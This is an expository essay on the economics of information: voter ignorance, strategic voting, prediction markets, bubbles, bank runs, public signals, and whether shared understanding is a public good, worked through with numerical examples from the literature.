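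Even when an election is as close as it can be, a single vote rarely decides it. If 100,000 other people vote by tossing coins, the chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 400. For a resident who would otherwise toss a coin herself, becoming informed changes the outcome only if there is a tie and her coin would have picked the wrong side. With £1,000 at stake for her, becoming informed is worth £1.26, which is hardly enough to compensate her for an evening's reading.

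But everyone else also gains £1.26 from her reading, or about £126,000 in all. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) attributes to the economist Hans Gersbach the point that one informed vote can benefit everyone, and notes that majority rule does not reward voters for this benefit. *The Equilibrium Coordination Problem in Elections with Costly Information* (Heese, 2022) shows formally that a voter stops acquiring information when a little more would cost her more than it is worth to her alone, whereas the electorate would do best if she continued until the cost exceeded its worth to all voters combined.

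This benefit has limits. In the city with the misleading leaflet, a tie is so unlikely that one more informed vote would help nobody, and about 4,100 people would have to learn the truth to change the result. The benefit to everyone also depends on voters wanting the same thing. Gersbach (2000), in *Public information and social choice*, proved that under any voting rule that meets some standard conditions, public information can make some voters worse off. Suppose a reform would give one of three equal districts 10 per head and cost each of the others 2, and nobody knows which district would gain. Each district expects to gain 2 on average, so all three vote for the reform. If the council announces beforehand which district would gain, the other two vote the reform down and that district does not get its 10.

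Voters who share what they learn may also leave the learning to others. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) models voters who can spend effort on establishing a fact, which spreads to everyone they are connected to. With more connections, each voter has more people who might find the fact for her, but each of those people tries less hard. Better-connected voters know more about facts that are easy to establish, such as how a politician voted, and less about hard ones, such as whether he is corrupt.

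*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) found that the majority can still get what it wants despite rational ignorance. Each voter's effort to become informed approaches zero as the electorate grows, but this need not spoil the result if the first small amount of information costs almost nothing. Suppose the cost of information rises with the cube of a voter's edge over a coin toss, and suppose the result stayed in doubt however large the electorate became. The chance of a tie would then fall inversely with the square root of the number of voters, and each voter's edge inversely with the fourth root. If the electorate became 10,000 times as large, each voter's edge would shrink to a tenth of its former size, but the effect of chance on the vote share would shrink to a hundredth. The small edges would then produce a clear majority for the right option, which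 contradicts the assumption that the result stayed in doubt.

This happy result depends on what voters expect of one another. In *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese shows that if voters initially favour one policy even slightly, Martinelli's model almost always has a second equilibrium. In this equilibrium, so many uninformed people vote for the initial favourite that it wins comfortably even if it is the worse policy. Because the election isn't close, voters have little reason to learn more. Which equilibrium an electorate ends up in may depend on custom, such as whether people expect one another to follow the news. Heese offers this as one explanation for the limited effects of voter-information campaigns, which make facts easier to get but don't change what voters expect of one another.

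Some evidence suggests that Downs was too pessimistic about how much voters learn. In an experiment reported in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Mechtenberg and Tyran, 2018), voters collected more information than standard theory predicts. In the model in *Elections and Market Provision of Information* (2013), rational voters also learn a good deal once there are news media, though they free-ride on one another and the coverage is worse than it should be.

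Caplan raises a different objection in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), arguing that voters hold confident, mistaken views that lean the same way. If they were merely ignorant, they would have no firm opinions, and their votes would resemble the coin tosses that let the informed 5% win. Some beliefs are pleasant to hold, and a false political belief does its holder almost no harm because her single vote won't change policy. He calls this rational irrationality and compares it to pollution, since one person's error is barely noticeable but millions of people making the same error produce bad policy that affects everyone.

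His evidence comes mainly from surveys. In one, 41% of Americans believed that foreign aid was among the two largest items in the federal budget, while only 14% believed this of Social Security. In another, 47% of non-economists thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists thought it was not a reason. Differences in income, job security, gender and race explained little of the gap between economists and the public on such questions.

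The foreign-aid finding is more convincing because anyone can compare the answers with the budget. The immigration finding shows public error only if the economists are right, which Caplan presumes unless there is specific reason to doubt them. Neither finding shows that voters are irrational. A resident who trusts the council leaflet because checking it would take an evening makes the same mistake as her neighbours without being attached to the belief. Misplaced trust and attachment to a belief can each push a voter's chance of being right below one-half, but the remedies differ. Reliable, easily available facts would help people who had trusted a bad leaflet, but would do much less for people who hold a false belief because they enjoy it.

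Caplan would rather leave more decisions to markets, or give graduates an extra vote. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* recommends decentralization, because someone choosing where to live decides her own outcome and so has a reason to study it. On extra votes, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, confirm that the best rule for a committee with a common goal gives abler members more weight, but using such a rule requires knowing who they are. The philosopher David Estlund objects that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the abler voters are in a whole electorate, and that people excluded on weaker grounds could rightly complain.

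### Borrowing other people's knowledge

Voters can also rely on other people's knowledge. Someone who has never read a laboratory report can follow a party, a trade union or a well-informed friend. Consider the city where uninformed voters are right with probability 0.45, and suppose one in 20 of the uninformed voters copied someone from the informed 5%. The expected share of correct votes would rise from 47.75% to 50.4%, and the right option would usually win.

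To do this, a voter has to know who is well informed and whether that person wants what she wants. She doesn't need to know whether anyone else is following the same advice. But cues can spread mistakes. In the city where the uninformed are right with probability 0.48, if one in 20 of them copied someone who was wrong, the right option's share would fall from 50.6% to 48.3% and it would lose. A party's million loyal followers all vote on the same judgement, so their errors do not cancel.

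Uninformed voters can also help by leaving the decision to informed ones. Suppose Ruth and Omar are the only voters, a coin toss settles ties, and Omar knows which option is right but Ruth has no idea. If Ruth abstains, the right option always wins. If she votes at random, it wins only 75% of the time. If there is also a third voter who always votes for option A, whatever the facts, Ruth should vote for B, even if she leans slightly towards A, because her vote cancels the third voter's and leaves the decision to Omar. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed this kind of reasoning in the 1990s, and Camara and colleagues cite evidence that poorly informed voters do sometimes abstain or appear to vote against their own interests.

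For this to work, Ruth must know that Omar is better informed than she is and know how the third voter will vote. She must also recognize her own ignorance, which is a serious problem in the city with the misleading leaflet. If the 95% abstained, the right option would win unanimously, but they believe the leaflet and see no reason to abstain. Strnad finds that abstention performs well compared with other ways of distributing votes, but assumes that each voter can accurately calculate her chance of being right. A voter who calculated that chance as 0.45 would vote for the other option.

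Voters with some information can also reason strategically, by considering only the case in which their vote breaks a tie. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, give the example of a vote on restrictions during an epidemic. Each voter privately sees a worrying sign with probability 0.9 if the virus is dangerous and 0.4 if it is not. Suppose 20 people vote as their signs suggest and split ten to ten. That split would be very unlikely if the virus were dangerous, because about 18 of them should then have seen a worrying sign. If danger and safety seemed equally likely at first, even a 21st voter who has seen a worrying sign should conclude from the tie that the odds are about 8,000 to 1 against danger. A 21st voter who reasons this way therefore votes against the restrictions whichever sign she saw.

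Such reasoning can improve on straightforward voting. In another of their examples, 20% of voters always want the restrictions, 30% never do, and 50% want them only if the virus is dangerous. The restrictions need 60% of the vote, and the worrying sign now appears with probability 0.8 if there is danger and 0.6 if there isn't. If the undecided half vote according to their signs, the expected share for the restrictions is exactly 60% when the virus is dangerous, so even in a huge electorate they pass only about half the time. But if undecided voters who see a reassuring sign still vote for the restrictions a quarter of the time, the expected share is 62.5% when there is danger and 55% when there isn't. A large electorate then almost always makes the right choice for the majority.

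Han and colleagues prove more generally that when no group of voters in a large electorate could gain much by changing their votes together, the outcome is almost certainly what the majority would choose if it knew the truth. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had proved a similar result for voters who change their votes only one at a time.

But in the example, voters who saw a reassuring sign have to vote for the restrictions a quarter of the time. If they did so three-quarters of the time, the restrictions would pass whether or not the virus was dangerous. To settle on the right rate, voters need to know how many others are undecided and how reliable everyone's signs are, and they need to expect the others to act on the same figures. Han and colleagues assume these figures are common knowledge. Their result does little to show that private accuracy is enough, because their voters make up for poor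 information about the virus with excellent information about one another.

Camara and colleagues propose paying people to acquire some of this information. Before a committee drawn from the population votes on a measure, each member predicts the result and earns a reward for accuracy. A member therefore has a reason to find out how the measure would affect her if knowing this would help her predict the result. With large enough rewards and a large enough committee, the choice is nearly the best possible in the favourable equilibria, and in every equilibrium it is at least about as good as picking whichever option looked better at the start. These guarantees assume that the organizer has unlimited money and that all members can discover their own interests at some finite cost. Camara and colleagues leave practical tests to future work.

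### A majority with nowhere to gather

An electorate can also fail when everyone has judged the options correctly. Suppose 100 people vote on three candidates, and the one with the most votes wins. Thirty-five prefer A, then B, then C. Twenty-five prefer B, then A, then C. The other 40 rank C first. Nobody would change her ranking if she learned more about the candidates. If everyone votes for her favourite, C wins with 40 votes, although 60 people prefer both A and B to C.

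If six of B's supporters switched to A, A would win 41 to 40. But a supporter who switches alone abandons her favourite, and C still wins. Goodwill doesn't solve the problem either, because if all of A's supporters switched to B while all of B's switched to A, B would have 35 votes, A would have 25, and C would still win. The 60 have to unite behind one candidate, but they disagree about which one, so each camp may hold out in the hope that the other will give way.

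Confidential letters showing how all 100 voters ranked the candidates would leave the 60 in much the same position as the silent town. A supporter of B would learn that A was the stronger challenger, but not whether B's other supporters knew it too. If a newspaper published the same figures, A's lead would make A the obvious candidate for the 60 to unite behind. A primary between A and B could have the same effect, provided that the losing camp accepted the result.

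A different voting rule can make this shared knowledge unnecessary. In a run-off between the top two candidates, the first round would eliminate B and A would then beat C by 60 to 40, even if all voters chose their favourite in each round and knew nothing about the other voters.

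## Models and records of markets: why being right may not pay

In the city with the misleading leaflet, the 5% of voters who had seen the laboratory results had only one vote each. A market would give them more influence. Suppose residents can trade a contract that pays £1 if an official inspection finds the water unsafe, and people who trust the leaflet will sell it for 20p. Anyone who has seen the results can buy from them without having to persuade them, and at that price she makes nearly 80p per contract at their expense. She keeps buying, with borrowed money if she can get it, until the price is close to £1.

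The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1965 that the stock market works much like this. If there are enough sophisticated traders, they sell whatever others overvalue and may burst a bubble before it grows. A minority with accurate beliefs would then be enough, and its members would not need to know what anyone else believed.

### What informed traders can correct

Election markets are a good place to look for this effect because many traders want one side to win. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied trades on Kalshi, an American exchange that began listing election contracts a month before the 2024 presidential vote. Its traders were 86% male, half were under 30, and their money came from areas where 28% voted Republican. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But people with more than 100 trades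 accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their trades was unrelated to the politics of their neighbourhoods. Kalshi's prices favoured Donald Trump, who won.

Crane and Strumpf measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the national race, Kalshi and three other market-based forecasters without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap amounts to about eight percentage points on a single election and Kalshi supplied the data. Giving the winner a 50% chance every day would score 0.25, and giving him 58% would score 0.18.

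The trading records are better evidence about who sets prices. On PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump in 2016, and registered Republicans put 58%. Crane and Strumpf argue that the limit kept profit-seeking traders from buying enough to outweigh the partisans. But limits also restrain rich traders who are wrong. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets with strict limits, and asks when a wealthy, biased minority could keep a price inaccurate without such limits. Accurate prices also depend on informed traders being willing to trade. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and argues that a bias can survive if few informed traders bet against it.

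Even a market full of willing, well-funded traders cannot reflect everything they know. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, considered traders who must pay for information. If prices already revealed all of it, nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, prices would reveal nothing, and paying would be worthwhile again. In their model, the supply of a share varies unpredictably, so uninformed traders can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Traders then buy information until the advantage it gives them just covers its cost. If ρ² is the proportion of the variation in the informed traders' knowledge that the price reveals, then

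1 − ρ² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/*n*,

where *c* is the cost of the information, *a* measures aversion to risk, and *n* is the ratio of the variation in returns that informed traders can foresee to the variation they can't. If *ac* is 0.05 and *n* is 1, the price reveals about 89% of what they know. Doubling the cost lowers this to 78%. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula, because extra noise makes information more profitable and attracts just enough informed traders to offset it.

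In this model, informed traders still earn enough from being right to cover the cost of their information. Informed traders do worse when other people's mistakes can grow before they shrink.

### Trading against people who stay wrong

The contract on the water pays out as soon as the inspectors report, but a share has no such date, and many of its owners plan to sell it. In *The General Theory* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice. A shrewd reader picks the faces she expects the others to pick, knowing that they are also trying to guess the average. These may not be the faces she finds prettiest, or even those she thinks the others find prettiest. Similarly, an investor who must sell a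 share next month needs to know what next month's buyers will pay, which depends on what they expect later buyers to pay.

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann modelled the resulting danger, called noise-trader risk, in 1990. Suppose a share worth £100 sells for £80 because most traders are too gloomy. An investor who could hold it until the price returned to £100 would make £20. But if she must sell next month, when the price is equally likely to be £100 or £62, she can expect to gain only £1 and might lose £18. Abreu and Brunnermeier explain in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) that short horizons and risk aversion limit how far such investors can correct a price. In another model by De Long and his three colleagues, informed traders make the error worse. They buy after good news and push the price too high because they expect to sell to trend-followers later.

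Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) added that most professionals invest other people's money. Suppose a manager puts £10 million of her clients' money into the £80 share, which buys 125,000 shares. The price falls to £60, which reduces the fund to £7.5 million. Her clients can't tell whether she or the market has made the mistake, so they withdraw £6 million, and she has to sell 100,000 shares at £60 to pay them. When the price reaches £100, her remaining 25,000 shares are worth £2.5 million. The clients have lost £1.5 million in total, although she was right about the share and they would have gained £2.5 million if they had waited.

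Like the 300 households that lost the levy vote, the fund manager loses because of other people's errors. Her forced sales also add to the pressure on the price when it is furthest from the asset's true value. A manager who foresees this keeps part of the fund in cash, so she does less to correct the price in the first place.

### A bubble that every professional has noticed

A market price can also stay wrong when all the professional traders know it is wrong and together have enough money to correct it. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a share's price starts to outgrow its true value on a date that nobody knows in advance. Enthusiasts keep buying and can absorb sales by some of the professionals, but the price collapses once enough professionals have sold. The professionals discover the overpricing one after another, and none knows whether she was among the first or the last.

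Suppose the price rises 2% a month faster than a safe investment, the news takes 25 months to reach every professional, and the bubble bursts once 80% of them have sold. Suppose also that the news seemed about equally likely beforehand to start spreading on any date, and that everyone waits equally long before selling. A professional about to sell can infer from the bubble's survival that less than 80% of the others heard before her, with every place in that range equally likely. The news takes 20 months to reach the first 80%, so she puts the chance of a crash in the coming month at about one in 20. Staying in for the month earns her an extra 2%, but a crash would cost her the excess part of the price. She therefore stays until the excess reaches 40% of the price, when her expected loss from a crash (5% of 40%) equals the 2% gain.

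If the true value has kept pace with the safe investment, the excess reaches 40% after about 25½ months. By then it is mutual knowledge among the professionals that the share is overpriced. The crash comes 5½ months after enough of them knew this to have caused it by selling. Abreu and Brunnermeier also describe cases in which too few professionals ever sell, so the bubble lasts until something else ends it.

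If the professionals all found out about the bubble together, and this was common knowledge, each would want to sell just before the others and the bubble would burst immediately. Public news can therefore cause a crash out of proportion to what it reveals about the share, because it lets people sell at the same time.

Unlike the silent town's residents, who all wanted the repair, the professionals profit from the delay. Only some of them can get out before the crash, and the losses fall on the rest and on the enthusiasts. The model also assumes that, before the crash, professionals can't tell from the price whether others are selling. Abreu and Brunnermeier believe that their main results would hold with a more realistic, noisy price, but they do not prove it.

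In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied how hedge funds invested as Nasdaq technology shares soared and then collapsed in 2000. They used quarterly filings to reconstruct the shareholdings of 53 hedge-fund managers. In one quarter of 1999, just before the final surge, the managers raised technology from 16% to 29% of their shareholdings. At the peak in March 2000, the figure was 31%, while technology made up only 21% of the market. The filings leave out bets on falling prices, but the funds' returns suggest that such bets did not cancel out the technology holdings.

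Ignorance doesn't easily explain these holdings. The managers tended to reduce their stakes in individual technology companies before those companies' shares collapsed, and a portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter. The managers had no such advantage elsewhere in the market. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the investor George Soros's largest fund, knew technology shares were overvalued but misjudged when the rise would end. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. Tiger Management, the large manager with the least money in technology, shut down before the bubble burst.

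This evidence counts against Fama's prediction more clearly than it supports any particular alternative. Managers who expected trend-followers to keep buying would have held similar shares to managers who were unsure when their rivals would sell, and the filings do not record what managers believed about one another. The funds also held only about 0.3% of all American shares, so their behaviour shows how sophisticated investors responded to the bubble, but not how much they affected prices.

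### Bank runs

In 1983, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw before one another. In a simplified version, 100 people each deposit £1,000, which the bank lends out. The loans will bring in £120,000 next year for the depositors who wait, but would fetch only £80,000 if sold today. Any depositor can withdraw her £1,000 today until the money runs out.

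If nobody withdraws, everyone gets £1,200 next year. If 40 people withdraw, the bank has to sell half its loans, and the other 60 share £60,000, so they get £1,000 each and gain nothing by waiting. Those who wait get only £750 each if 60 people withdraw, and nothing if 80 do. So a depositor who has checked every loan and knows that the bank is sound should still withdraw if she expects more than 40 others to.

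Even if everyone were told that the loans are good, and this became common knowledge, a run could still happen, because everybody waiting and everybody running would both be stable outcomes. Deposit insurance prevents runs by making it safe to wait whatever other depositors do, much as the town's residents could safely sign a petition that was void without 400 signatures.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, was weaker than the bank in the model, because its assets had lost value as interest rates rose. But its depositors had good reason to watch one another. Many were technology start-ups that shared investors and kept in touch on Twitter, and insurance did not cover most of their money. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) counted 6,528 tweets about the bank between 8 and 13 March that contained words associated with a run, such as "withdraw",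 about five times as many as for First Republic, the next most discussed bank, which failed in May.

In a 2025 revision of the paper, Cookson and colleagues estimate that banks with a large presence on Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during it. Heavy Twitter attention to a bank also predicted falls in its share price over the following hours, especially if the bank was already vulnerable. The revision found that negative wording did not make runs worse. An earlier draft estimated the difference in losses at 6.6 points and found that negative tweets mattered, so the size of the effect and the role of negative wording are uncertain.

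If tweets influence depositors by showing them what other depositors are seeing, attention should matter more than tone. But widely shared tweets also bring facts about weak banks, and some falsehoods, to people who had not heard them. The results can't fully separate these two effects, and banks that people discuss a lot on Twitter may have depositors who would have left quickly anyway.

Payments between banks provide a more direct record of withdrawals. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used them to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, of which only two failed. The 22 tended to have weak finances, but many equally weak banks escaped runs. A disproportionate number of the 22 had publicly traded shares. Cipriani and colleagues take this as evidence that coordination mattered, since a falling share price is a public signal. A few large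 depositors made most of the withdrawals, rather than crowds of small savers, and the surviving banks got through the runs by borrowing.

### When a public signal leads people astray

Public information can also do harm when nobody is trying to get out before the others. In a 2002 model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, each trader tries to choose a number close to both the true value of something and the other traders' numbers. She has a private estimate of the value, and everyone sees a public estimate. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the private estimates have precision β and the public one has precision α, a trader who cared only about the true value would give the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). If she gives a weight *r* to matching the others, the equilibrium weight is larger, α/(α + β(1 − *r*)), because the public estimate also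 helps her predict their choices.

Suppose *r* is 0.75 and each private estimate is eight times as precise as the public one. The public estimate deserves a weight of one-ninth, but the traders give it one-third because each is responding sensibly to the others. As a result, the squared distance between their numbers and the truth is, on average, a third larger than it would have been without any public estimate.

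The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this result requires unusual conditions. Making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is never more than one-eighth. Publishing an estimate is worse than publishing nothing only if α/β is below 2*r* − 1, which is less than 1, so publishing an estimate at least as precise as the private ones always helps. In the example, a public estimate half as precise as the private ones would do no harm, and one equally precise would reduce the average squared error by about a third. A central bank with a large research staff is unlikely to know much less than a typical trader.

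Another objection is that Morris and Shin measure harm only by how far the traders' numbers are from the truth, which leaves out the benefit traders get when their numbers are close to each other. Murayama (2025) includes this benefit in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* and finds that public information makes nobody worse off if everyone cares equally about matching others. It can still harm people who care about matching less than those around them do.

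In one of Murayama's examples, Bob and Carol want mainly to match each other and don't try to match Ann, a newcomer who wants to get the facts right and also to follow Bob. Suppose Bob and Carol each give a weight of 95% to matching the other, Ann gives 30% to matching Bob, and private estimates are 19 times as precise as the public one. Bob then gives the public estimate a weight of 51%, though its precision would justify only 5% if he cared only about the facts. Having the public estimate helps Bob and Carol match each other, which cuts each one's expected loss by more than 60%. But it raises Ann's by nearly 40%, because it draws Bob further from the facts and she can't stay close to both. With ten newcomers in Ann's position, their combined losses exceed what Bob and Carol gain.

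As in Svensson's reply, the public estimate must be fairly poor for Ann to lose. The private estimates must be more than about four times as precise. But someone in her position may also keep useful information to herself because Bob and Carol would rely on it too heavily if she shared it. Murayama shows that this can happen even when sharing costs nothing and would benefit the group as a whole.

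## Whether shared understanding is a good nobody can be excluded from

Ann, the newcomer in Murayama's example, loses because of what Bob and Carol believe. Other people's beliefs also hurt the 300 households that lost the levy vote and the depositors of a sound bank during a run. Cases like these can lead people to call shared understanding a public good. UNESCO's Windhoek+30 Declaration of 2021 made a similar claim about information. A commentary in Project Syndicate describes a public good as one "from which everyone benefits, and none are excluded".

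Economists use a stricter definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out. A good is public only if it is both non-rival and non-excludable, so something that affects everyone is not necessarily a public good. A streetlight meets both conditions, but a film in a half-empty cinema is only non-rival, because the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket.

"Shared understanding" can mean a piece of information, the effects of other people being informed, or common knowledge. Some of these fit the definition of a good nobody can be excluded from much better than others.

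### What a subscription can keep from people

Information is non-rival, but its owner can often charge for it. Suppose a newspaper would have to spend £5,000 to test the town's water. Six hundred households would pay £10 for the results, and the other 400 would pay only £4. The paper makes the most money by charging £10, which brings in £6,000 but leaves 400 households without the results, even though sending the results to them too would cost nothing more. The economist Joseph Stiglitz (2021) says in *The Media* that, in general, private suppliers produce too little of such a good and, where they can, restrict its use inefficiently.

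The restriction rarely lasts, because subscribers talk to their neighbours. That helps the 400 households, but if enough of the 600 wait to hear the results second-hand, the paper couldn't recover its £5,000, so it never tests the water.

The effects of other people being informed are much harder to sell by subscription. If the paper's readers get the water main repaired, clean water also reaches households that never paid for the results. Labaree (2021) makes the same point about public education in *No Exit*. Parents who choose a private school still live among citizens and workers taught in public schools.

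Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model another benefit of this kind. Publishers can produce true reports or cheaper false ones. Some readers can tell them apart and ignore the false ones, while the rest read both. If all readers value news equally, nobody publishes false reports when the share of readers who can tell, plus the cost of a false report as a fraction of the cost of a true one, is at least 1. Suppose a false report costs 40% as much as a true one. If 60% of readers can tell, no new reports are false, and the other 40% get honest news because of other people's judgement. If only half can tell, 56% of new reports are false, assuming readers' interest declines at the rate used in the paper's diagrams. The model leaves out reputation, which would give publishers a further reason to be honest.

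Common knowledge doesn't fit the definition neatly. A resident can't buy it just for herself, because it exists only when others have it too. A group can keep it from outsiders, as when the members of a cartel all know of a planned price rise and their customers don't. But a town that needs 400 signatures weakens its own demand with every resident it keeps out of the square, whereas a newspaper that turns away a reader loses only her fee.

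### An effort worth making that nobody makes

Suppose a society of 1,000 people might adopt a bad policy that would cost each of them £100. One person can lower the chance of its adoption by 0.0002 if she spends £10 worth of time studying the policy and explaining it to others. Her effort is worth 0.0002 × £100, or 2p, to her and £20 to the whole society. The total benefit is twice the cost, but someone who counts only her own gain won't spend £10 to get 2p.

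If the effects add up, 1,000 such efforts would lower the chance by 0.2, and everyone would pay £10 for a gain of £20. But a person who left the work to the other 999 would gain £19.98 and pay nothing. She would make the effort out of goodwill only if she cared about every other person's loss about half as much as her own.

Stiglitz (1999), in *On Liberty, the Right to Know, and Public Discourse*, argues that most voters are not perfectly selfish but limit the time and energy they will give to the public interest. Official secrecy makes information harder to get, so voters with no special interest in a decision leave it to those who have one. If secrecy raised the cost of the effort from £10 to £25, the effort would no longer be worthwhile even for society as a whole.

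The figure of 0.0002 is an assumption, and some votes are far less responsive. In the city where 5% of voters were informed and a leaflet misled the rest, one more informed vote was worth almost nothing to anyone, although several thousand more would have changed the result.

In *collective action*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) describes the same incentive among farmers who want a tariff. Each would get the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the lobbying organization, and his dues alone would almost certainly not change the outcome. A member's share of the benefit from what she does for the group falls from a tenth in a group of ten identical members to a millionth in a group of a million. Olson concludes that large groups act in their common interest only if they have something like a tax, or "selective incentives" that go only to contributors. Farm organizations in several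 countries, for example, collect most of their dues out of members' rebates from associated cooperatives and insurers.

Stiglitz's argument that markets undersupply information concerns the people who produce it. Bruns and Himmler ask why a rational voter would pay journalists to investigate politicians when her vote is unlikely to matter. For a long time newspapers could fund this work with money from advertisers, who paid to reach their readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model what happens when search engines, social media and AI systems take over part of those readers' attention. In their diagrams, these intermediaries' share of the time people spend looking for news rises from 20% to 40%. With the figures behind the diagrams, the stock of accurate information eventually falls by about a fifth. If the share rose slightly above 50%, the stock would dwindle to nothing, because producing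 new information costs more when there is less to build on.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet present those figures as illustrations, not measurements. They also allow that better technology could lower the cost of producing news enough to increase the stock. Markets do not undersupply every kind of information. People can spend too much on learning something slightly before their rivals, because much of the gain comes at the rivals' expense.

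### Leaving, hedging and forming clubs

Well-informed people can escape some of the damage from other people's mistakes by emigrating, buying private substitutes or hedging (taking a position that pays off if things go badly). They can also form clubs. Fifty households that knew about the water could hire a tanker together and refuse to serve anyone who hadn't paid. How much of the damage they can avoid depends on the decision.

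| Decision | What an informed person can arrange for herself | What she still shares with others |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | A better school for her own child | Fellow voters and workers from the other schools |
| Investment | A portfolio without the overpriced shares | Lost jobs and failed banks after a large crash |
| Epidemics | A vaccine, or some weeks at home | Full hospitals and a longer outbreak |
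| War | Little, unless she leaves the country | Attack, conscription and taxes |
| National law | Little, unless she leaves the country | The law itself |

Schools and investment funds can turn people away, so knowledge about them directly benefits the person who has it, even if some of the wider effects reach her anyway. In war, epidemics and national law, most of the harm or benefit comes from what the whole country does. Even then, the effects are non-excludable only for people who stay. People can escape them by emigrating, but a person facing a loss of £100 will not move abroad to avoid it.

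The International Growth Centre's *Transparency* reports a field example of the difference. Households in villages with more access to community radio were more likely to buy bed nets against malaria, and their children were more likely to be able to read. But better-informed citizens did not receive greater benefits from public spending. They even paid government officials for nets that were supposed to be free. We would expect this if information helps mainly where a household can act alone. But it doesn't show why the villagers got no more from the government. The cause might have been free riding, villagers' uncertainty about one another, or officials who would have ignored any complaint.

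Private protection can also weaken the common effort. Suppose there is an even chance that the society of 1,000 adopts the bad policy, and anyone can pay £35 for protection against £80 of the £100 loss. On average the protection saves a buyer £40, so she is £5 better off. She would be £10 better off if everyone made the £10 effort instead, but she can buy protection without waiting for the others. Once protected, she would lose only £20 under the policy, so her own gain from making an effort against it falls from 2p to 0.4p. Once more than 625 people have bought protection, one person's effort is worth less than £10 to all 1,000 combined.

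In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organization and complaining to it. Stiglitz argues that people usually can't leave public bodies, so they have to rely on informed complaint. *Taking Voice Seriously* adds that leaders should respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and that problems arise between these extremes. The half-protected society is in that middle position, because its members can avoid enough of the loss to stop complaining but still suffer from the rest.

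### People with more at stake

A person or firm with enough at stake may pay for the good by themselves. If an insurer had to repay £60 of each person's £100 loss, the bad policy would cost it £60,000. An effort that lowered the chance of that policy by 0.0002 would then save the insurer £12 on average, so it would spend the £10, and everyone else would benefit without paying. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Too little of the good would still be provided if later efforts achieved less than earlier ones, because the insurer would stop once an effort lowered the chance by less than about 0.00017, although the society would gain from any effort that lowered it by more than 0.0001.

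A large group of people with ordinary stakes could do the same by pooling the cost. If 800 of the 1,000 shared the cost of one effort, each would pay 1.25p and gain 2p. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup like this has its own collective action problem. And if its members stopped work to punish the people outside it, they would hurt themselves too.

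High stakes can also give people a reason to mislead others. A firm that expected to gain £60,000 from the bad policy could spend £10 on misleading people and gain an expected £12, if that raised the chance of adoption by 0.0002. The 1,000 people would together lose an expected £20, but none of them would lose enough to pay for a response. Some traders likewise profit from other people's errors, and Stiglitz describes tax committees adding provisions that favour particular firms at midnight meetings. Such people do not benefit from an informed public and would pay to prevent one. In the example, society is still better off without the policy, because the 1,000 would lose £100,000 and the firm would gain only £60,000. But once the firm's gain is counted, an effort that lowers the chance of adoption by 0.0002 is worth only 0.0002 × £40,000, or £8, which is less than the £10 it costs. If the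 firm gained more than £100,000, the policy would raise total wealth, and the case against it would have to rest on who loses.

Shared beliefs can also be false. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet treat circulating falsehoods as a public bad, like pollution, and correcting them as another undersupplied public good. Common belief can make a falsehood more dangerous by allowing people to act on it together. Residents who each privately suspected a harmless factory of poisoning the water might all stay at home, but they might march on the factory if the mayor made the accusation in the square. The value of common knowledge therefore depends on whether the belief is true and what people do with it.

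### Which failures the label explains

The free-riding example does not depend on what the 1,000 people believe about one another. Even if what everybody knew were common knowledge, each person would still get back 2p for £10 of effort. The public-good label therefore supports the claim that a well-informed group suffers from other people's errors, especially in decisions, such as war, whose effects nobody can escape without leaving the country. It also helps explain why the errors persist when correcting them would be worth the effort.

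It gives much less support to the claim that a fully informed public can fail to act because nobody knows that the others are informed. In the silent town, a successful demand was worth 5 to a household that signed it and 4 to one that didn't, so any resident who expected it to succeed would have signed rather than leave it to others.

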